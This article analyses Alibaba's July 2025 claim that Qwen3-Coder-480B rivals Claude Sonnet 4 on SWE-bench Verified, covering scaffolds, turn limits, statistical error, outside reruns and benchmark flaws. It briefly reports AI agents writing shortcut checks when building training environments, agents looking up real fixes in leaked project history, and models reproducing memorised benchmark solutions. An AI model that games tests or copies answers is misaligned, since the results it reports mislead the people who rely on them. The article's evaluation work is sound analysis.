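# Qwen3-Coder-480B and its claim to come close to Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified

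## What did Alibaba release in July 2025, and what does SWE-bench Verified measure?

On 22 July 2025 the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released the programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct. The team described it as the best open model on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software bugs. The team also said its results were comparable to those of Claude Sonnet 4, which the American company Anthropic does not offer for download.

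The claim was interesting because Qwen3-Coder is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public. If it matched Claude Sonnet 4, anyone with enough hardware could run or modify a coding system about as good as one of Anthropic's. Qwen's model card calls the model "comparable to Claude Sonnet" on coding and browser tasks in general. On SWE-bench Verified specifically, Alibaba Cloud ranked it first among open models "even without test-time or inference scaling", meaning without using extra computation on each task, for instance by making several attempts and choosing one.

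The developer Simon Willison covered the release on 22 July (Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-Coder*), but Reuters' *Alibaba launches open-source AI coding model* (2025) dates Alibaba's announcement to 23 July. That is probably why some databases give the later date.

### One task from start to finish

Every SWE-bench task begins with a problem reported on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) reproduces one run in detail, on a task from scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. A user had found that a component named `RidgeClassifierCV` rejected the option `store_cv_values`, even though other parts of the component relied on it. The report, or "issue", contains a few lines of code that trigger the fault, the result the user expected, and the error message they got.

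The AI system receives this text and a copy of the project from just before the maintainers fixed the bug. It has to find the faulty lines itself. In the original benchmark, the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33 lines.

In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first listed the project's folders. It then wrote a short script from the user's example, ran it and got the same error. The error occurred because `RidgeClassifierCV` builds on a more general component that already accepted the option, but never passed the option to it. The model added `store_cv_values=False` to the list of accepted arguments, passed its value to the general component, and submitted the change after 12 steps. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV* reference page shows that the human maintainers arrived at the same list of arguments.

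Then comes the grading, which relies on tests the model has never seen. They come from the project itself. When a contributor fixes a bug, the proposed change (a "pull request") often includes small programs that check the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the two groups of tests that the grader runs:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone.
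- Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the human fix, so a failure here means that the model's change has broken something else.

OpenAI shows a hidden test from another task, in the algebra library sympy. A function there crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that the function now returns that expression correctly. A model's fix may differ from the human contributor's, but it gets no credit unless every required test passes. Anthropic found that, because the tests are hidden, a model often stops after wrongly judging its fix correct.

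The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks where the submitted change passes all the required tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so one percentage point is five tasks.

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program to open files and run scripts for it. This program, called the scaffold, gives the model a prompt and tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Anthropic's scaffold in this example offered two tools, one for typing commands into a shell and one for viewing and editing files. A turn is one cycle in which the model acts and the scaffold returns the result, such as running the script and getting the error back. The scikit-learn bug took a dozen turns, but on some tasks the model worked for more than 100 before submitting.

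A SWE-bench score depends on the model, the scaffold and the limit on turns. The scaffold can make a very large difference. OpenAI cites results for GPT-4 on a smaller version of the benchmark that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench team runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that provides only a command shell. Alibaba measured its main scores in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold with a fuller set of tools.

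### Where the 500 tasks come from

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

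Some of those tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the issue described scikit-learn ignoring an option, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not access. To remove such cases, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed about 68% of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could and drawing the rest at random, and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

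The resulting test is cleaner but narrower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knows the code could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. A high score shows that a system can make small, well-described repairs in well-known Python projects, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can design new software or work in private code. The tasks are also public, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because they increasingly reflected how much of it had appeared in a model's training data.

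### The model

The label "480B-A35B" means that the model has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A conventional network uses all of them to process every token (a word or a piece of one). Qwen3-Coder is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, work on each token. The model has 62 layers and 160 experts, and a routing step selects 8 experts for each token. About 7% of the parameters are active, a little more than the 5% that 8 in 160 would suggest, because some parts of the network run for every token.

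The model therefore takes less computation to run than its size suggests, but a computer still has to hold all 480 billion parameters in memory. Willison cites a report from Awni Hannun, who ran a heavily compressed version on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. That version used 272 GB and generated 24 tokens a second.

The model can take in 262,144 tokens at once, and about a million with YaRN, a technique for extending a model's input beyond the length it was trained on. Agents need this capacity because the files they open and the output of their commands accumulate from turn to turn. In Anthropic's tests, many successful runs used more than 100,000 tokens.

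Qwen3-Coder has no separate reasoning mode, so it gives its reply or next command without first writing out a long stretch of reasoning. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 series included a version that does write out its reasoning first, offered the same month.

Alibaba released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products.

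### How Alibaba trained it

The first stage was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Alibaba used 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, according to The Decoder. It first used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to clean and rewrite noisy data, according to the launch announcement.

Alibaba then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team first used coding tasks that a computer can check by running the answer. It looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, and it automatically generated test cases for a broad range of practical work instead of concentrating on competition puzzles.

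Running tests is a good source of reward because nobody has to read the answer. A person or another model must judge the quality of an essay, which is slow or unreliable, whereas a script can check whether code passes its tests millions of times at little cost. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a later paper on Qwen models, gives some idea of the effect. It used this same pass/fail signal to train a much smaller Qwen3 model, whose score rose from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual benchmark related to SWE-bench.

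However, the reward is only as good as the tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team had AI agents build test environments for a successor model. Some agents produced checks that took superficial shortcuts, which the team had to detect and remove.

In the last stage it described, Alibaba extended the method from single answers to long tasks. The model had to plan, use tools, read the results and try again over many turns, much as it would on SWE-bench. Each attempt needs its own working copy of a software project where the model can run commands, and training takes a huge number of attempts. Alibaba therefore built a system on its own cloud that ran 20,000 of these environments in parallel. The team credited this system for the model's SWE-bench Verified result.

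For the learning step, Alibaba used its own method, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the method. Reinforcement learning has to track how far the model has moved from the version that produced the attempts. The older method, GRPO, does this token by token, while Alibaba's uses the probability of the whole response. The paper reports that this made training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

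Most of the rest is unknown. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open releases are, lists no documentation of the pretraining or later training data in its *Qwen-Coder* entry. Alibaba did not release the base model (the version before the later training), and its public code contains only sparse examples of fine-tuning.

The successor's report explains how the team turned GitHub pull requests into training tasks. The team split each one into the buggy code, the fix and the tests, much as in SWE-bench, and removed any that overlapped with the benchmarks. Alibaba has given no such account for the 480-billion-parameter model, so outsiders cannot check whether its training data included the benchmark's test tasks.

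### Qwen Code and other tools

Alibaba released Qwen Code, an open-source agent for everyday programming work, alongside the model. It runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. A developer asks for a change in ordinary language, and Qwen Code serves as the scaffold that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands.

Qwen adapted the tool from Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, which is also under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the tool's documentation, Qwen describes its main contribution as changes to the parser, which finds tool requests in the model's text and turns them into actions. The changes were necessary because Qwen3-Coder writes these requests in its own format. A mismatch between the format and the parser can make a model fail a task. In their own benchmark runs, Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks because they repeatedly failed to call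 the tools they had.

Developers could use Qwen3-Coder without Alibaba's tool. The launch announcement included instructions for Cline, another coding agent, and for Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal agent. In both cases, the user changed a setting to send the tool's requests to Alibaba's servers. A programmer could therefore keep using Claude Code with Qwen3-Coder in place of Claude.

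## How close to Claude Sonnet 4 was the claimed score, and under what conditions?

In Alibaba's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder scored about one percentage point below Claude Sonnet 4 and about three points below the score Anthropic had published for Sonnet 4. Alibaba ran both models in OpenHands, while Anthropic used its own scaffold.

Alibaba's launch table has a row for each condition, and Unsloth's *Qwen3-Coder: How to Run Locally* reproduces it in full. These are the SWE-bench Verified rows for the three strongest models:

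| Scaffold and turn limit | Qwen3-Coder | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, 100 turns | 67.0% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| OpenHands, 500 turns | 69.6% | 70.4% | no score |
| Developer's own scaffold | no score | 72.7% | 65.8% |

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, which had released it less than two weeks earlier.

With a limit of 100 turns, Sonnet 4 solved 340 of the 500 tasks, Qwen3-Coder 335 and Kimi K2 327. With a limit of 500 turns, Sonnet 4 solved 352 and Qwen3-Coder 348.

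The turn limit affected the scores more than the choice between these two models did. With the higher limit, Qwen3-Coder solved 13 more tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 12 more. Comparing Qwen3-Coder's 500-turn score with Sonnet 4's 100-turn score would wrongly suggest that Qwen3-Coder was ahead. Extra turns do not help every model, though. *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, from the cloud company Nebius, reports results for a smaller Qwen3-Coder model, with 30 billion parameters, on 484 of the tasks. Its score fell slightly, from 51.9% to 50.0%, when the limit rose from 100 turns to 500.

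### Which scores to compare

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 72.7% comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*. According to BestHub's summary of the methods in *Claude 4 and Claude Code Released*, Anthropic gave the model two tools, a command shell and a file editor, and scored it on all 500 tasks. It left out a planning tool it had used with the previous Sonnet model. The editor replaces one piece of text with another. In the version Anthropic described for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the old text has to occur exactly once in the file, or the model gets an error message and can try again.

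Sonnet 4's higher score probably does not come from its ability to write out long reasoning before it answers, which Qwen3-Coder lacks. Moonshot's comparison table lists Sonnet 4's 72.7% among results without extended reasoning.

The OpenHands scores show how the models perform with the same tools and the same turn limit, and the gap there is 1.0 or 0.8 points. Someone choosing between two complete systems may care more about the best published single-attempt result for each model. Those results are 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, a gap of 3.1 points, or 15 to 16 tasks. Comparing 67.0% with 72.7% gives a gap of 5.7 points, but it isn't a good comparison for either purpose because it combines Qwen3-Coder's tighter turn limit with the scaffold that suited Sonnet 4 best.

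Even the OpenHands comparison is not perfectly fair, because the same tools may suit one model better than another. There is some evidence that Sonnet 4 did better with simpler tools. *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, by the software company Bloop, reports that Bloop's agent scored 71% with Sonnet 4 in at most 70 steps, about as well as Sonnet 4 did with 500 turns in OpenHands. Bloop got its best results by removing its custom tools and keeping only the two that, by its account, Anthropic had trained the model to use.

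Alibaba has not said which scaffolds it used to train Qwen3-Coder, so outsiders don't know whether OpenHands was one of them. Alibaba also chose the settings for both models.

The comparison of best results may be unfair to Qwen3-Coder, which might have scored higher than 69.6% in a different scaffold. Anthropic presumably chose a scaffold that worked well for Sonnet 4, whereas Alibaba published no score for Qwen3-Coder in a scaffold of its own.

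These conditions easily get lost when people copy a score. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training coding agents, includes a table that credits Sonnet 4's 72.7% to Anthropic but lists the scaffold as SWE-agent, an open-source program. A reader of the table would think Sonnet 4 and several open-weight models had used the same scaffold.

### Whether 500 tasks can separate the models

The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs that the benchmark could have included. Another 500 of the same kind would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

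standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For Qwen3-Coder's 67%, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, which is roughly twice the gap to Sonnet 4. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, from 63% to 71%.

Sonnet 4's score has a similar error. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 3.0 points. The 100-turn results would then be compatible with a true lead of almost 7 points for Sonnet 4, almost 5 points for Qwen3-Coder, or anything in between. They are too imprecise to establish which model is better or whether the two are equally good.

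Both models worked on the same 500 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other missed help to show which is better, because the rest were either easy enough for both or too hard for both.

If Sonnet 4 solved 35 tasks that Qwen3-Coder missed, and Qwen3-Coder solved 30 that Sonnet 4 missed, the gap would still be five tasks, but its standard error would be about √65, or 8 tasks, which is 1.6 points instead of 3.0. If the models disagreed on only 25 tasks, 15 one way and 10 the other, the standard error would fall to 5 tasks, or one point.

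A five-task gap is too small to show that Sonnet 4 is better, even in the clearest possible case, where it solved five tasks that Qwen3-Coder missed and the models agreed on everything else. Two equally good models that disagreed on five tasks would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16, and statisticians usually ask for less than one in 20. The three-point gap, which is 15 or 16 tasks, would pass this test if the systems disagreed on fewer than about 60 tasks. Alibaba's table gives only totals, so readers cannot check whether they did.

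Scores also vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can solve a task on one run but fail it on the next. Anthropic's 72.7% would be 363.5 tasks, which no single run can produce, so it must be an average of several runs. Every SWE-bench Verified score that Alibaba reported for Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4 in OpenHands corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which is consistent with single runs. If they were single runs, chance affected them more than it affected Anthropic's average.

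### The open-model record

Alibaba claimed the record among open models "without test-time scaling", which rules out making several attempts at a task and submitting the most promising one. In that approach, the attempt is chosen without access to the hidden tests.

Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. In Nebius's 100-turn tests, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder solved 51.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 67.3% in at least one of five attempts. A selector that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would therefore have raised the score by about 15 points, but real selectors make mistakes and gain less.

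Moonshot had reported that Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in a single attempt with a shell and an editing tool, and 71.6% when it made several attempts and an internal scoring model picked one. Anthropic used a similar method to raise Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%. Alibaba published no score with multiple attempts for Qwen3-Coder, so it would be wrong to compare its 69.6% with Sonnet 4's 80.2%.

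The record claim holds against Kimi K2 if the comparison includes only single attempts. Qwen3-Coder's best score was 3.8 points (19 tasks) higher, although the two companies used different scaffolds. With the same scaffold and 100-turn limit, the lead was 1.6 points (eight tasks). A lead that small could be due to chance, so the evidence for a record score is stronger than the evidence that Qwen3-Coder was the better model.

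With multiple attempts allowed, Kimi K2 had a published score of 71.6%, 2.0 points higher than Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen wrote in its launch post that its model led open models "without test-time scaling", which readers can take as limiting the comparison to scores achieved without that extra computation. Alibaba Cloud wrote "even without", which suggests that Qwen3-Coder beat rivals that did use it. Kimi K2's score contradicts that stronger reading.

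The line between the two categories is also somewhat arbitrary, because limits of 100 and 500 turns both count as a single attempt, though the higher limit lets a model use much more computation on a task.

Even on single attempts, Qwen3-Coder's lead soon shrank. By September 2025, *Kimi-Dev* listed an updated Kimi K2 at 69.2%, two tasks behind Qwen3-Coder's best result.

### How far the scaffold can move a score

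The best evidence on scaffolds comes from the Qwen team itself. For the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* in 2026, the team ran several newer models in three scaffolds, with up to 300 turns per task. It removed links to the online projects, along with other branches and tags, so that the models could not look up the real fixes in the project's later history. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Verified:

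| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.6 points, or 38 tasks, lower with its worst scaffold than with its best. That difference is more than seven times the gap between Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4 in OpenHands at 100 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by only 1.2 points, so the effect of a scaffold differs between models and can't be corrected for with a fixed adjustment.

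The models' ranking also changed with the scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 was 5.4 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's later and smaller coding model, in SWE-agent, but 2.7 points behind it in mini-SWE-agent. A comparison in any one scaffold, even a fair one, therefore mostly shows how the models rank in that scaffold.

With tools and a single attempt, Sonnet 4's published score was 6.9 points above that of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Moonshot also tested both models with Agentless, which leads a model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it decide what to do next. Under Agentless, each model had to produce one code change without running tests, and Kimi K2 scored 51.8% to Sonnet 4's 50.2%. Sonnet 4's advantage apparently came more from working with tools over many turns than from writing a fix in one go.

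Training is one reason for these differences. The Qwen team trained models on trajectories, which are full records of an agent's actions and the results it saw, and then tested them in other scaffolds. More training improved performance in the scaffold that produced the trajectories, but little of the gain carried over to others. Training in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, though the reverse worked moderately well. The team attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialised for this kind of task.

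The format of tool requests also matters. One scaffold may expect requests in JSON, a common data format, while another uses tags like those in a web page. The Qwen team measured how often models exactly followed the formats of five coding tools. GPT-5.2 did so 84.0% of the time with one tool and 14.0% with another. The team also found that training on more formats raised the SWE-bench Verified score, even with the same amount of training data.

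The headline scores of 67.0% and 69.6% came from OpenHands. The launch table has no separate SWE-bench Verified score for Qwen Code, so anyone who downloaded it on launch day could not tell from these scores how well it worked with Qwen3-Coder.

Later evidence is mixed on whether Qwen models perform best in Qwen Code. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends pairing them partly because a small Qwen model did its best coding work in Qwen Code in a May 2026 Nvidia benchmark. But the Qwen team found that Qwen3-Coder-Next scored lower in Qwen Code (25.8%) than in two versions of another scaffold, Terminus 2 (34.2% and 36.2%), on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. The two results come from different models and tests, and neither gives a figure for the original Qwen3-Coder in July 2025.

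### The rest of the launch table

Alibaba compared the models on 13 tests of agentic work, which covered coding, web browsing and the use of other tools. Qwen3-Coder beat Kimi K2 on all 13, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. It also beat DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on all 12 tests for which the table lists a DeepSeek-V3 score.

Qwen3-Coder scored higher than Sonnet 4 on six tests, the same on two and lower on five. Its largest lead was on Mind2Web, a test of browsing tasks, where it scored 55.8% to Sonnet 4's 47.4%. It also led by 54.7% to 53.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bug-fixing tasks in other programming languages. Sonnet 4's largest lead was on BFCL-v3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, where it scored 73.3% to Qwen3-Coder's 68.7%.

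Some of these comparisons may also mix scaffolds. On the original Terminal-Bench, Alibaba listed 37.5% for Qwen3-Coder, 35.5% for Sonnet 4 and 30.0% for Kimi K2. The Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 scores are identical to those Moonshot had published from its in-house scaffold, so Alibaba may have copied them instead of rerunning the models. Moonshot had measured only 25.0% for Kimi K2 in Terminus, an openly available scaffold. Alibaba's table does not list the scaffold used for Qwen3-Coder, and the model's two-point lead over Sonnet 4 is smaller than the five-point gap between Kimi K2's scores in the two scaffolds.

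## Did the result hold when others tested the model?

Two outside teams that reran Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified got scores about two to five points below Alibaba's. Neither team ran Claude Sonnet 4, so their results don't show how close the two models are. Others tested both models in scaffolds other than OpenHands, and Sonnet 4 led by at least four points each time.

### The closest reruns

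Nebius came closest to repeating Alibaba's test. It ran Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands v0.54.0 with the same limits of 100 and 500 turns. The model solved 64.7% (±0.5) of the tasks with 100 turns and 66.5% (±0.4) with 500, while Alibaba had reported 67.0% and 69.6%.

Nebius used 484 of the 500 tasks because it had trouble applying the human-written fixes for the other 16 on its systems. Such omissions are common. The research group Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks, and it notes on its SWE-bench page that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on only 477.

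The 16 missing tasks cannot explain the whole shortfall. Nebius's scores correspond to about 313 and 322 solved tasks. If Qwen3-Coder had also solved all 16, it would have reached 329 and 338 out of 500 (65.8% and 67.6%), still below the 335 and 348 that correspond to Alibaba's scores.

Random variation between runs may explain some of the remaining gap. Nebius's ± figures are standard errors for an average over several runs, probably five, since it also reports how many tasks the model solved in at least one of five attempts. Multiplying by √5 gives the typical variation of a single run, about 1.1 points at 100 turns and 0.9 at 500. Alibaba's scores look like single runs. A somewhat lucky run could have put Alibaba 2.3 points above Nebius's average at 100 turns, but the 3.1-point difference at 500 turns is harder to explain by luck.

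The settings probably mattered too. Nebius limited the model to 131,072 tokens, half of what it can take in, and switched off the OpenHands features that shorten the history when a model runs out of room. Some long attempts may therefore have filled the available space before reaching the turn limit. This would matter most at the 500-turn limit, where the shortfall was larger. Nebius also warns that results can change significantly between OpenHands releases.

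But a longer context did not restore the score in the other rerun. *Inference and Verification*, from the documentation for the agent framework Uni-Agent, reports that Qwen3-Coder averaged 64.2% over four runs with up to 500 turns and a 256K-token context. Uni-Agent's set-up may produce slightly lower scores for Qwen models in general. Its score for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder is 2.7 points below Nebius's at the same turn limit, and its 67.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next is at least three points below the scores the Qwen team reported in each of three scaffolds.

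Nebius's 66.5% for Qwen3-Coder is almost four points below the 70.4% that Alibaba listed for Sonnet 4, but that difference isn't a reliable measure of the gap between the models, because Sonnet 4 might also have lost a few points under Nebius's settings.

### Both models with only a shell

The SWE-bench team's Bash Only leaderboard is closer to a neutral comparison. The team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a shell-only agent with a core of about 100 lines of code. Under the SWE-bench rules, it also sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero when the model allows it.

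When SWE-bench (2025) announced the leaderboard on 31 July, nine days after Qwen3-Coder's release, Sonnet 4 was in first place with 65%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the more exact figure of 64.9%. It also reports that Sonnet 4 scored 72.4% in SWE-agent with extra tools, almost as high as in Anthropic's own scaffold.

Qwen3-Coder's score in mini-SWE-agent is less certain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) covers all 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 18 September 2025. Two entries used Qwen3 models, and they scored 69.6% and 55.4%. The 69.6% score matches Alibaba's 500-turn result in OpenHands. The 55.4% score is probably from Qwen3-Coder in mini-SWE-agent, because most of the weaker entries from August 2025 were runs of different models in that scaffold.

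If so, Sonnet 4 led by 9.5 points, or about 47 tasks. That is roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With a bare shell, Sonnet 4 would have scored 5.5 points lower than it did in OpenHands with 500 turns, and Qwen3-Coder 14.2 points lower.

A gap that wide would mean that the two models were comparable in OpenHands but not in general. The shell-only result is not necessarily a better measure of their ability than the OpenHands result, though. A bare shell may have suited Sonnet 4 better, as its results with simple tools in Bloop's tests suggest. The zero temperature may also have hurt Qwen3-Coder, since Qwen recommends more random settings, which Nebius used. Alibaba's later Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about the same in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands, so it did not share Qwen3-Coder's weakness, if it was one.

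Another low score comes from *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents cope when users also edit the code. On ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen3-Coder averaged 57.2% over three runs, the lowest of nine models, which were mostly much newer and did not include Sonnet 4. With the user edits added, its score fell to 40.7%, the largest drop of the nine.

### Other tasks and newer tasks

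Both models have been tested on two benchmarks whose tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 tasks in ten programming languages. Some are bug fixes, while others involve adding features, speeding up code, writing tests or repairing a broken installation. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, requires larger changes than SWE-bench Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files. The SWE-bench Pro scores below come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

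| Benchmark | Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Coder | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Compass | SWE-agent | 31.8% | 27.2% | 4.6 |
| SWE-Compass | Claude Code | 32.9% | 21.9% | 11.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | SWE-agent | 42.7% | 38.7% | 4.0 |

Qwen3-Coder was the best open-weight model in SWE-Compass with both scaffolds, which supports the half of Alibaba's claim about open models. With the SWE-agent scaffold, it beat Sonnet 4 at building new features, 17.9% to 16.5%, but trailed on the other seven task types. On bug fixing, the type closest to SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4 led 24.5% to 20.3%.

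Alibaba suggested that Claude Code users keep Anthropic's tool and swap in Qwen3-Coder. In Claude Code, however, Qwen3-Coder's score fell by more than five points, while Sonnet 4's rose slightly. On refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, Qwen3-Coder's score halved from 24.1% to 12.1%.

The pairing seems to have been a large part of the problem. In SWE-agent, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder scored 6.5 points higher than the 30-billion-parameter version, but in Claude Code it scored only 0.3 points higher.

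Xu and colleagues also looked at why attempts in SWE-agent failed, using 600 failures from each model. For Qwen3-Coder, 42% of the failures were incomplete fixes or fixes that caused new problems, compared with 32.7% for Sonnet 4. Misreading the task was about equally common in both. However, Sonnet 4 was used to classify all the failures, including its own.

The SWE-bench Pro result is weaker evidence. Sonnet 4 led by about 29 of 731 tasks, and with that sample size the true difference could be anywhere from a one-point lead for Qwen3-Coder to a nine-point lead for Sonnet 4. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, Sonnet 4 had up to 250 turns per task and no spending limit. Scale gave some other models only 50 turns and a spending cap, so the comparison is fair only if Qwen3-Coder ran on the same terms as Sonnet 4.

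OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew that advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Many of the faults would lower both models' scores, but tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. If Qwen3-Coder produced more incomplete fixes here, as it did in SWE-Compass, those tests may have inflated its score.

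Neither benchmark rules out contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Scale chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them but do not prevent it. SWE-Compass took some of its tasks from existing benchmarks.

SWE-rebench avoids this problem by collecting new GitHub issues every month, so models released earlier cannot have been trained on them. In Nebius's 100-turn test, Qwen3-Coder solved 36.3% of 49 tasks from September 2025, far below its 64.7% on SWE-bench Verified. It may have memorised some of the older tasks, or the new ones may be harder. GLM-4.5, another Chinese open-weight model, fell by a similar amount, from 64.4% to 33.8%.

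By February 2026, Qwen3-Coder was well behind newer models. SWE-rebench (2026) gives it 44.7% on 57 tasks from that month, ranking it 29th of 34 scored systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60.0%, and the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had 65.3%. Qwen3-Coder's score had risen from 36.3%, but the tasks were different and SWE-rebench had started to supply the names of functions that some hidden tests call, so the rise doesn't show that the model had improved. SWE-rebench had also retired Sonnet 4 from the leaderboard in January, so the February results don't compare it directly with Qwen3-Coder.

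Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B* page also does not compare Qwen3-Coder with Sonnet 4 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0. It lists 27% for Qwen3-Coder, the same as for a July 2025 model from xAI and six points below a June 2025 model from Google DeepMind.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified itself

In September 2025, researchers found that some agents could look up the bug fixes they were supposed to work out themselves. The copy of a project that an agent received was supposed to stop just before the fix, but some copies still contained later history, and an agent could find the fix by searching it. Agents running Sonnet 4 were among those affected. The benchmark's maintainers replied that the flaw had affected few runs.

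That is more reassuring about a ten-point gap between two models than about the five-task gap between Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder in Alibaba's 100-turn test. If one model had looked up a few more answers than the other, their order could have changed.

OpenAI found more widespread faults in SWE-bench Verified before it stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

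The most common problem, which OpenAI had tried to remove in 2024, was tests that require a detail missing from the issue. In one remaining task, from the Python tool pylint, the hidden test imports a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. Other tests check for fixes that the issue does not describe. A sympy task describes one fault in a root-finding function, but its tests also check two other faults that the human contributor fixed at the same time.

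Both models faced the same tests, so these faults mostly lower both scores. They matter more to the comparison if one model's training data included the human fix, because that model may then use the name that the test requires. OpenAI noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model referred to an option that Django added in a later version, and the hidden test required that option.

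OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given little more than the task's ID.

OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4 or Qwen3-Coder. Both were probably trained on code from these popular projects, but nobody has shown which memorized more of it. Qwen3-Coder may trail Sonnet 4 by more on other benchmarks because it benefited more from familiar tasks on SWE-bench Verified. But those benchmarks also used other scaffolds, so Qwen3-Coder being better suited to OpenHands would explain the larger gaps equally well.

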